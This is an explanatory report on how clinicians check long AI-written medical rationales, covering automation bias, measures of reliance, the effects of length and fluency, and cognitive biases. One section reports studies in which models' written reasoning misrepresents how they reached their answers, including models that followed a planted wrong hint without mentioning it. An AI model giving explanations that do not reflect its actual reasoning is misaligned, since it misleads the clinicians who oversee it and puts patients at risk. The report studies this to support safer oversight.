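# Why clinicians struggle to verify long AI-generated rationales: length, coherence, time pressure and automation bias

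## What does a clinician check when reviewing an AI's reasoning?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that generates text. In medicine, LLMs suggest diagnoses, recommend treatment and draft or summarise clinical documents. Their output often includes a rationale, which is the written reasoning for a conclusion. Researchers call a rationale a chain of thought when it is a sequence of steps leading to an answer. LLMs make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who reads the output and decides whether to act on it. How well this works depends on what the clinician has to do to catch a mistake.

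In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman has been short of breath on the stairs for two months and has fainted once. Her physician consults the clinic's LLM, which can access her record. It returns a diagnosis of severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and a recommendation to refer her for valve replacement. A page of reasoning follows: the result of her last heart ultrasound, the criteria for severe stenosis, a note that breathlessness and fainting are typical of it, and the conclusion that the valve explains both symptoms. The physician can accept, edit or reject the page.

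### Four things that can be wrong

The AI's rationale may misstate a fact from the record. For example, the LLM may write "severe" where the ultrasound report has "moderate", a substitution that *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes in one summary. The physician can check this against the ultrasound report. That is quick if the rationale links to the report and tedious if she has to hunt for it, but either way she gets a definite answer. Some errors are harder to spot. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found imaging findings that no source report contained. They also found aortic measurements in which the LLM had confused exercise values with resting ones, an error that is hard to notice because the number does appear in the record.

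An AI's rationale may contain a false medical claim. For example, it may put the threshold for severe aortic stenosis at a valve area of 1.5 square centimetres, when the usual threshold is 1.0. The clinician can't check this against the patient's record, so she has to know the threshold or look it up. She is least likely to know it outside her own specialty, where she also has most reason to consult an LLM.

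An inference can fail even when every fact and claim behind it is true. The patient has stenosis, and stenosis causes fainting, but it doesn't follow that stenosis caused this faint, because an arrhythmia could have caused it instead. Looking things up won't reveal the error, so the physician has to think of the rival explanation herself and ask whether the evidence distinguishes between the two.

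Finally, the LLM may have left something out. Suppose a blood test last month showed marked anaemia, which can cause breathlessness on its own, and the rationale doesn't mention it. Every sentence in the rationale can still be true, so a clinician can't find the omission without comparing it with the record. An experienced physician might notice that there is no blood count, because she knows what a work-up for breathlessness needs, but she still has to open the record to find out whether the omission matters. If nobody ordered the test, she won't find the answer there either.

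The time and effort needed to verify an AI's output depend on the type of error. Checking a misquoted ultrasound may take a clinician under a minute, but checking for omissions takes nearly as much time and effort as working up the case from scratch, which is the work the LLM was supposed to save.

Omissions are also common. In the chart-review evaluation, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented content. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 LLM recommendations on breathing support. They found incorrect content in the explanations of 3 cases and clinically important information missing in 6. Both samples are small, and the counts probably understate omissions because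 they include only what reviewers noticed.

### Automation bias, from cockpit to clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error, and one page can easily produce both. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, such as referring the woman for surgery on a moderately narrowed valve. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, such as leaving her anaemia untreated. In this field, "omission" can also mean the LLM's own failure to mention a fact.

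Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, whatever the reason. Appropriate reliance means rejecting wrong output and also accepting correct output, because a physician who rejected everything would avoid overreliance but get no benefit from the system.

Careful clinicians can also rely too much on AI. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who believes that her AI system diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% probability of condition A. The patient's history fits, so she treats for A, but the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous. They suggest that overruling the system may feel to her much like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

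Research on automation bias began in aviation, as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* recounts. In a simulated engine fire in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The main work connecting this research to medicine is *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of 74 papers. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports the numbers more fully.

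Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on spotting errors in drug orders. Participants given faulty computer output made 231 wrong decisions out of 427, compared with 172 out of 407 for those working without it. The pooled estimate is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Because about 42% of decisions were wrong even without computer output, a wrong answer that matches wrong advice is weak evidence that the advice caused it.

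Goddard identified many factors that might worsen automation bias but could confirm few of them. Inexperienced users tended to rely on the software more, though they also benefited most from it. Users relied on it more when they trusted it and less when they were confident in their own judgement, and Goddard suspects that the balance between the two is the main driver of reliance. Heavy workloads and complex tasks mostly increased reliance, but in one study people inspected the data more closely in harder trials.

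The evidence on each remedy comes from one or two studies. People followed wrong advice more when the screen displayed it prominently. They relied on a system more appropriately when it showed an updated confidence level with each piece of advice, and when it presented information instead of commands. Training and accountability gave mixed results. Making users aware of how a system reasons improved their reliance on it, but too much detail on the screen made them less cautious. These last two findings conflict for a page-long rationale, which supplies both the reasoning and the detail.

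All this evidence predates LLMs. The advice in the pooled experiments was text, but none of it resembled a page of argument. Goddard also complains that few studies set out to measure automation bias, and that they rarely stated how accurate the software was.

### How studies measure reliance

In the standard method, researchers plant errors in the advice for some cases, leave it correct in others, and observe how participants respond. The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that participants accept.

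Outside laboratory studies, nobody plants errors for clinicians to find, so evaluators review real consultations afterwards. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, set in African primary care, evaluators judged that 115 LLM responses contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to have adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. These figures don't show what the clinicians would have done without the LLM, and some may already have been planning the same thing.

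Researchers can avoid this problem by recording a judgement before the advice appears, then counting how often a correct first judgement becomes a wrong one. They call this change a negative consultation, and Goddard considers it the clearest measure of automation bias. In four studies, it occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI predictions. The negative consultation rate was about 7%.

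Such rates look low partly because they are calculated over all cases, including the many where the advice was right. If a system errs in 10% of cases and its wrong advice overturns a correct judgement in 6% of all cases, then 60% of its errors lead a clinician to abandon a correct judgement.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

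The weight measures how far a pathologist moves from her first estimate towards the AI's. If she first estimates 30% tumour cells, sees an AI prediction of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. It is zero if she ignores the AI and one if she adopts its figure. The weight does not measure harm, since the same 0.5 is an improvement when the AI is right.

Overall accuracy, which studies of assisted diagnosis most often report first, can completely hide the harm that assistance does. In one study that Goddard reviewed, clinicians' correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after they used an information system, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. In another, 12% of cases gained a correct diagnosis and 6% lost one. The invented figures below show how much harm overall accuracy can hide. In this example, the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100.

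| | Physician correct, working alone | Physician correct, with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cases where the AI is right | 68 | 87 |
| 10 cases where the AI is wrong | 7 | 3 |
| All 100 cases | 75 | 90 |

The physician's accuracy rises by 15 points to 90, but in the ten cases where she needed to disagree with the AI, she goes from seven correct to three. A physician who approved everything unread would also score 90. Only those ten cases, in the middle row, distinguish reviewing the AI's work from simply approving it. As the AI improves, such cases become rarer, so a study must be larger to measure how well physicians catch its errors.

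### The written reasoning and the model's actual process

The page on aortic stenosis may not describe how the LLM got to its answer, though a physician will naturally read it that way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and they collect evidence that chains of thought often are not faithful. In one example, researchers traced the internal computation by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. Part of it was a kind of lookup for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had got the answer, the model described schoolbook addition with carrying. Of the 35 medical AI papers in the paper's sample of work on chain of thought, 14 depended on the chain being a true account of the model's process.

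The most worrying clinical result comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, in which Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 exam-style medical questions with an added line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations and almost none of the other two models' explanations.

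In other experiments, researchers delete the evidence that a rationale cites and ask the question again. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passage behind a single reasoning step, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 questions, in which only 23.3% of the cited clinical concepts proved necessary to the answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the model cited all three in support of DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosomal disorder. Deleting the jaw and palate findings did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect did.

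These deletion tests are weaker evidence than they seem. A good diagnosis often rests on several findings, any of which would nearly suffice, and a good doctor would not change her mind if one were removed. Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts were necessary less often when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was incorrect (40%), and they suspect that the models used shortcuts and explained the answers afterwards in clinical language. But easy questions with many redundant clues would produce the same pattern. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on what the steps contribute.

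In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed a clinical detail in a question and checked whether the model's rationale reflected the change. They asked one model which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then replaced "acute" with "chronic". The new rationale still discussed the acute illness and reached the same drug. Across the models tested, 72.9% of such edits were reflected in neither the rationale nor the answer. Most of these were small open models. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the original answer remained defensible after nearly every edit, so an unchanged answer proves little, but a rationale that still describes the original case is harder to excuse.

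The share of reasoning steps necessary to the answer varies between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) covers 16 larger models. In the general-purpose ones, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In the reasoning version of Grok-4, 48% were necessary on medical questions. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may be unable to solve hard problems without its written steps.

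Good rationales do tend to accompany good diagnoses. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten models diagnosed hospital patients, and their reasoning was scored on how closely it matched an expert panel's. These scores correlated strongly with the scores for their diagnoses (0.85 over 3,033 pairings of case and model). The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, but a justification composed after the fact for a correct diagnosis would also score well. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, and that the only way to find out whether it did is to change something and see what happens. A clinician can't determine this by reading the rationale, however carefully.

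The page is still useful as an argument. If the physician confirms the ultrasound result, the criteria and the inference, and finds nothing missing from the record, the diagnosis is well supported however the LLM reached it. But that support comes from her checks, and a page that only looks sound doesn't provide it. Suppose the referral letter in the woman's file had opened with "severe aortic stenosis?". The LLM might have taken the diagnosis from the letter, much as the models in the hint experiment took their answers from the hints, and then used the ultrasound to justify it. Nothing on the page would show this, and the physician would mistake the referring doctor's guess for a second opinion.

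## Do longer explanations make errors easier or harder to find?

A longer rationale could help a physician find a mistake. If the LLM quotes the valve area instead of returning only "severe aortic stenosis", she has a specific number to compare with the ultrasound report. But a longer rationale also contains more statements that could be wrong, and she may take its length as a sign of careful work. Researchers have tested some of these effects, mostly on texts far shorter than a page and often with readers who know little about the subject.

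### Length and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of lengths. The researchers showed 179 people an LLM's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers gave no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (a median of 9 words). Others came with a short explanation (a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). The long explanations were what the models wrote when not asked to be brief. Each participant judged 40 questions, each in only one version. The researchers balanced the versions across participants, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the differences between lengths.

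Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without explanations, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The long explanations raised confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike, without helping participants tell them apart. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Participants scored 0.57 without explanations and 0.54 with long ones, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

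The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers did much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore held usable information about their likely errors that the explanations left out. The researchers then looked only at trials where the explanation's wording happened to match those probabilities, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model had rated unlikely. In those trials, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they then chose themselves were no more accurate.

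These participants had little knowledge to check the explanations against. On the multiple-choice questions they agreed with the LLM 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the LLM's original answers. A longer explanation doesn't help someone who doesn't know the physics to find the flaw in it, though a cardiologist reading about valve areas would be better able to spot an error.

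Other studies of LLMs have reached similar conclusions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. The human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on surface cues, including length, formality and the number of citations.

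Length may even be a reason for suspicion. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model got 93 right, and its reasoning tended to be longer when it was wrong. Reasoning under 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, was strongly associated with a correct answer. Seven errors are too few to support a length cut-off, and hard questions probably produce both long reasoning and mistakes. Even so, these results give physicians no reason to find long reasoning from this model reassuring.

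### Finding planted errors

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can find a particular mistake, which confidence ratings don't show. The participants were 24 professionals, a few of them in healthcare. They read GPT-5's responses to 15 items adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. In one item, GPT-5 had to decide whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each response had a short analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the 15, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis intact. They sorted the responses into three groups by length and estimated how often participants judged them correctly.

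| Length of response | Wrong responses rejected (95% interval) | Correct responses accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 71% (53% to 85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% (72% to 88%) |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% (54% to 93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers without overwhelming them. The data offer only weak support for this. The intervals overlap, and the seven wrong responses average only two or three per length group, so one glaring error among the medium ones could produce the peak. Each item also had only one response, so nobody saw the same error in a shorter or longer text. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were fairly short.

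The low detection rates matter more than the differences between them. Participants needed no outside knowledge to catch these errors, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning just above it. Yet they rejected fewer than a third of the short and long wrong responses, when tossing a coin would have rejected half. Some noticed the contradiction, and one described "a switch at the end". Clinicians face a different problem, because the conclusion of a wrong medical rationale usually agrees with the text above it, and the mistake is somewhere earlier.

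Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, put the errors inside the reasoning. Their 50 participants read solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, some with a single wrong calculation or false premise, and had to say where the error was. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they liked also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so this is evidence about layout more than length. It does suggest that asking clinicians which explanation they prefer is a bad way to choose one. (Interfaces that divide the text for checking come up later in the report.)

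### Clinicians given more explanation

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six other clinicians involved in breast cancer care to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images at a time, first without help and then with an AI system that was 81% accurate and gave more explanation with each set. The system first gave only a diagnosis, then added the probability of each diagnosis, then marked the tumour's estimated location, and finally showed which areas it was more and less confident about.

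Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians did better with the AI than without it in every condition, but more explanation didn't improve on the diagnosis alone. Accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis alone, the same with probabilities added, and about 7 percentage points lower in both conditions that marked the tumour. Clinicians also took longer with the fullest explanation and found the system harder to understand. The researchers conclude that the diagnosis alone was the best of the four designs.

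This result doesn't prove that detail hides the AI's errors. All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, so fatigue or a harder set of images could have lowered the later scores. They also agreed with the AI less often with the fullest explanation than with the diagnosis alone. The AI was right about four times in five, so they could have lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice rather than by relying on the AI too much.

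There was also little sign of mental overload. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that clinicians rated the task no more mentally demanding with fuller explanations. Their stress rose significantly only in the condition that first marked the tumour's location. The only hint of overreliance was that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the AI's stated certainty was 90% or more. But the explanations were percentages and marked-up images, and a radiologist takes in an outline on a scan quite differently from a page of prose.

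The best evidence in favour of longer explanations comes from a study of prose explanations, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a few lines of history and one or two scans. They typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a menu. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

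| | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| AI's only or top diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| The same gain, adjusted for length and time | 2.1 | −4.8 | 4.6 |
| Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

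(The ranges in the last row cover wrong diagnoses with correct and with incorrect explanations. GPT-4 never gave a correct step-by-step explanation for a wrong diagnosis.)

The radiologists who read step-by-step rationales were the most accurate. They scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the brief-answer group (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). This lead shrank to 2.5 points when the researchers adjusted for the length of the AI's output, the length of the radiologists' own answers and the time they took. But the regression can barely separate the effect of length from that of format, because everyone in a group read the same 20 outputs and average length therefore didn't vary within a group.

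Spitzer and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when the AI was wrong. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the brief answer. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with a step-by-step rationale, which was no lower than in the brief-answer group. They did better with step-by-step reasoning than with the brief answer because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 and because they accepted its correct diagnoses more often (91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90%). GPT-4 alone also beat every group of radiologists, so almost anything that made them defer to it more would have raised their scores on these cases.

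The researchers checked whether differences in the AI's accuracy explained the result. The step-by-step group kept its lead after they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but the lead disappeared when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step rationales, 96% with the list and 90% with the brief answer. The researchers note that this restriction discards the cases where AI support made the most difference.

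Comparing the list with the step-by-step rationale is more useful for judging the effect of length, because the two were nearly the same length. Radiologists followed the list's top diagnosis, when it was wrong, at least twice as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis from the step-by-step rationale. The two formats were wrong on different sets of cases (seven for the list, four for the step-by-step rationale), which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large and word count can't account for it. The paper's explanation is that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

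Extra length can also consist of evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then read an LLM's answer with its sources and judged whether each source supported it. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The supportive sources were not assigned at random, and harder questions may have produced both misleading sources and less certain physicians. Even so, in most of those 23 cases, physicians gave up a correct answer after checking the evidence as a careful reviewer should.

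### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. Spitzer and colleagues mainly report overall accuracy, which rises when people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. Steyvers and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, using models that were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions. The two experiments found similar results for rejecting wrong advice. Lay readers became no better at it with longer explanations, and radiologists did no better with 189 words than with 63. The radiologists did become more willing to accept correct advice, but lay readers showed no such selective gain. Expertise is the obvious reason for this difference, though no experiment here gave the same text to experts and lay people.

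The experiments also differ in how much time and effort it takes to establish whether an output is correct. The radiologists had the scans in front of them and a case history averaging 55 words. When the step-by-step rationale cited a mass in the right eye, they could check it at a glance. The physician with the breathless patient has a record that may run to hundreds of pages. A rationale that cites twelve findings from it gives her twelve things to look up, so the detail that helped the radiologists would take her far more time and effort to use.

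Whether a longer explanation makes errors easier to find also depends on what the added words say. A sentence that quotes the valve area can expose a wrong diagnosis, because the physician can compare it with the report. A general remark that stenosis is a serious condition of older people doesn't help her find the error, and it may make her more confident in the diagnosis, as added length does for lay readers. Word counts don't distinguish between these two kinds of sentence, so an experiment that varied checkable evidence and padding separately would be more informative than another comparison of short, medium and long explanations.

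### How errors add up over a long text

A simple calculation shows why length could matter even if each individual claim were as reliable as before. Suppose a rationale makes n factual claims, each of which is wrong with probability p, and the physician catches a wrong claim with probability d. Any one claim is both wrong and missed with probability p(1 − d). If the claims are independent of one another, and so are her chances of catching them, the probability that at least one error survives her review is:

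1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

The table uses an invented error rate of 2% per claim.

| Physician's catch rate | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 18% | 45% |
| 30% | 13% | 35% |
| 60% | 8% | 21% |

A physician who catches 60% of errors lets at least one through in about 8% of ten-claim rationales and 21% of thirty-claim ones. To make the longer text as safe as the shorter one, she would have to catch about 87%. If tiredness or skimming halves her catch rate to 30%, she lets at least one error through in about 35% of thirty-claim rationales. Whether catch rates do fall as medical rationales get longer is unknown. Friedman and colleagues' estimates for medium and long responses, 54% and 31%, are close to the two catch rates in the table, but they come from a few contradictory conclusions in texts of at most 150 words. The section on time pressure covers the effect of reading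 time.

Independence is a strong assumption. One misread valve area can make the five sentences that build on it wrong, so real errors tend to cluster. For a given error rate, clustering means fewer rationales contain any error, and the physician has several chances to notice a problem in those that do. Her lapses cluster too, because a physician who has decided to trust the page may miss every error on it. The formula also counts trivial errors along with dangerous ones, and it leaves out omissions, since anaemia that the LLM never mentioned isn't one of the n claims.

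A longer rationale can make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch. Suppose it includes three sentences that don't fit the patient, and the physician has an independent 30% chance of noticing each mismatch. She then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of realising that something is wrong, compared with 30% if the rationale had included only one of those sentences. But the added length can also introduce small errors, so whether it helps overall depends on how many of the added sentences she can check and whether she checks them.

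### Rationales of a page or more

There is almost no evidence on how clinicians check a rationale of a page or more. The longest explanations in these experiments averaged about 210 words, and a single-spaced page holds around 500. Ordinary chatbot output already reaches the top of the tested range. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers to real questions about drug therapy. The chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and a maximum of 441, while the physicians' had a median of 77.

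*ReTrace* (2025) tested how people handle the long, raw reasoning that some models write out. Readers judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases, and they did no better with two graphical displays of the same reasoning. But the questions were easy and had clear answers, so readers could check the answer without relying on the reasoning, which a physician can seldom do with a diagnosis.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a clinical test. In 60 simulated consultations, an AI system from Google interviewed an actor playing a patient, wrote a full clinical note with the patient's account, findings, assessment and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician read the note beside the transcript, edited the note, and either approved the message or asked to see the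 patient. In other consultations, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants did the interview and wrote the note under the same procedure. The final decisions were better when the AI had interviewed the patient and written the note.

This is a realistic amount of reading, and the transcript gave the reviewers something to check the note against. But the experiment varied who wrote the note, not how long it was. The quality of the final decision also depends on both the draft and the review, so a better draft would have produced better decisions even if the physicians had approved every note unread. An example note from the AI, reproduced in the paper, omits that the patient might need hospital care, and comparing the note with the transcript would not reveal the omission.

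## Why do coherent explanations make wrong answers convincing?

The page on severe aortic stenosis could mislead the physician even if it were short, as long as it read well and each sentence seemed to follow from the last. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in the early days of ChatGPT, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Groups of 16 online workers judged whether difficult claims were true. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT. People who read the explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as those who read the passages (73%), and needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claims. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations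 as on the right ones, and often commented that the explanation looked convincing.

Current models make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot. Several habits of mind could explain why physicians miss them. Some affect a physician before she has weighed any evidence, and others affect how she looks for it.

### Fluency as a sign of truth

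People tend to judge text that is easy to take in as more likely to be true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) summarise psychological research in which people found explanations compelling even when the explanations had little content, or content that experts considered irrelevant. Surface cues like these influence people more when they lack time or knowledge. An LLM writes fluently whether or not it is right, so its fluency is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

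In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. For a small copying job, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one. It didn't help for a large job, which suggests that people inspect a reason more closely when agreeing would inconvenience them. Approving a page of AI reasoning takes a busy physician very little effort at the time, so the physician may not inspect it closely.

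Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, looked for a similar effect with AI-written text, using LLMs in place of human readers. The LLMs judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be. Forecasts came with either a written account of how the forecasting model had reached them, an account of a different week's forecast, or no account. Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions, but average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 without text to 3.95 with the matching text and 3.90 with the mismatched text. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the increases were tiny, and the one for mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance.

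A second test in the same paper produced a much larger effect. The researchers fed the forecasting model distorted data and asked the LLM readers whether its forecasts were reliable. The readers recognised the bad forecasts 30% of the time without a written account and 15% with one. The accounts correctly described how the model had used the distorted numbers, which made a senseless forecast sound reasonable. No one has yet tested whether people would respond the same way.

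*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how a confident tone, one ingredient of fluent text, affects human readers. In the study, 800 online workers each read one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 40%. Yet readers agreed with the verdict, and said they trusted the system, about as much with either wording. The confident tone seems to have made them check less, so a hospital that surveyed its clinicians' trust in an AI system could miss the effect.

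### The first answer as an anchor

An anchor is a starting value that pulls later judgements towards it. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

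A physician has better grounds for staying close to an LLM's diagnosis than to a number from a wheel of fortune. The words "severe aortic stenosis" could anchor her even without an explanation. The explanation gives her more reasons to stay with that diagnosis, and by the end of the page she may be asking how severe the stenosis is instead of what is making the patient breathless.

Anchoring is well established in psychology, but direct evidence on LLM advice in medicine is thin. According to *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, retrospective studies found that biases contributed to about three quarters of diagnostic errors, and one major source was sensitivity to prominent but irrelevant details. But reviewers usually know how a case ended and may find bias too easily. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored about the same whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after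 forming their own (85% and 82%). These averages can't rule out anchoring, because anchoring on the AI's opinion improves a clinician's score when the AI is right.

### Looking for support

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes. Unlike anchoring, it can make further checking counterproductive. If the physician believes the page, she may open the record, find the breathlessness and the faint, and count both as support for stenosis, although they also fit an arrhythmia or anaemia.

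Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had ample time to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first gave their own probabilities for the two answers, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They gave their probabilities again, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave them a final time. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

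The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in the reasoning made people more confident in the conclusion.

Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat useful. There are also possible explanations other than confirmation bias. A question that misled GPT-4 may have misleading material about it online, and a layperson could misread a page on surgery without being biased. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show some people the opposite answer before the same search. The closest comparison is a group of ten people who researched the questions without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as those who had AI, and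 two of them outscored all 106 freelancers, but ten people are too few to show which explanation is right.

In 1984, the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues found that people show less confirmation bias when they explicitly consider the opposite possibility, which suggests a way to test the mechanism. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a chatbot about four problems each, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading both sets of arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

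Si and colleagues also tested showing readers arguments both for and against a claim. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, readers who saw both sides were right 56% of the time instead of 35%. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. By these figures, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. A hospital might still accept lower overall accuracy if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. But the arguments for the wrong side can also be convincing, and ChatGPT could invent facts to support false claims.

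### Steps that fit together and steps that fit the patient

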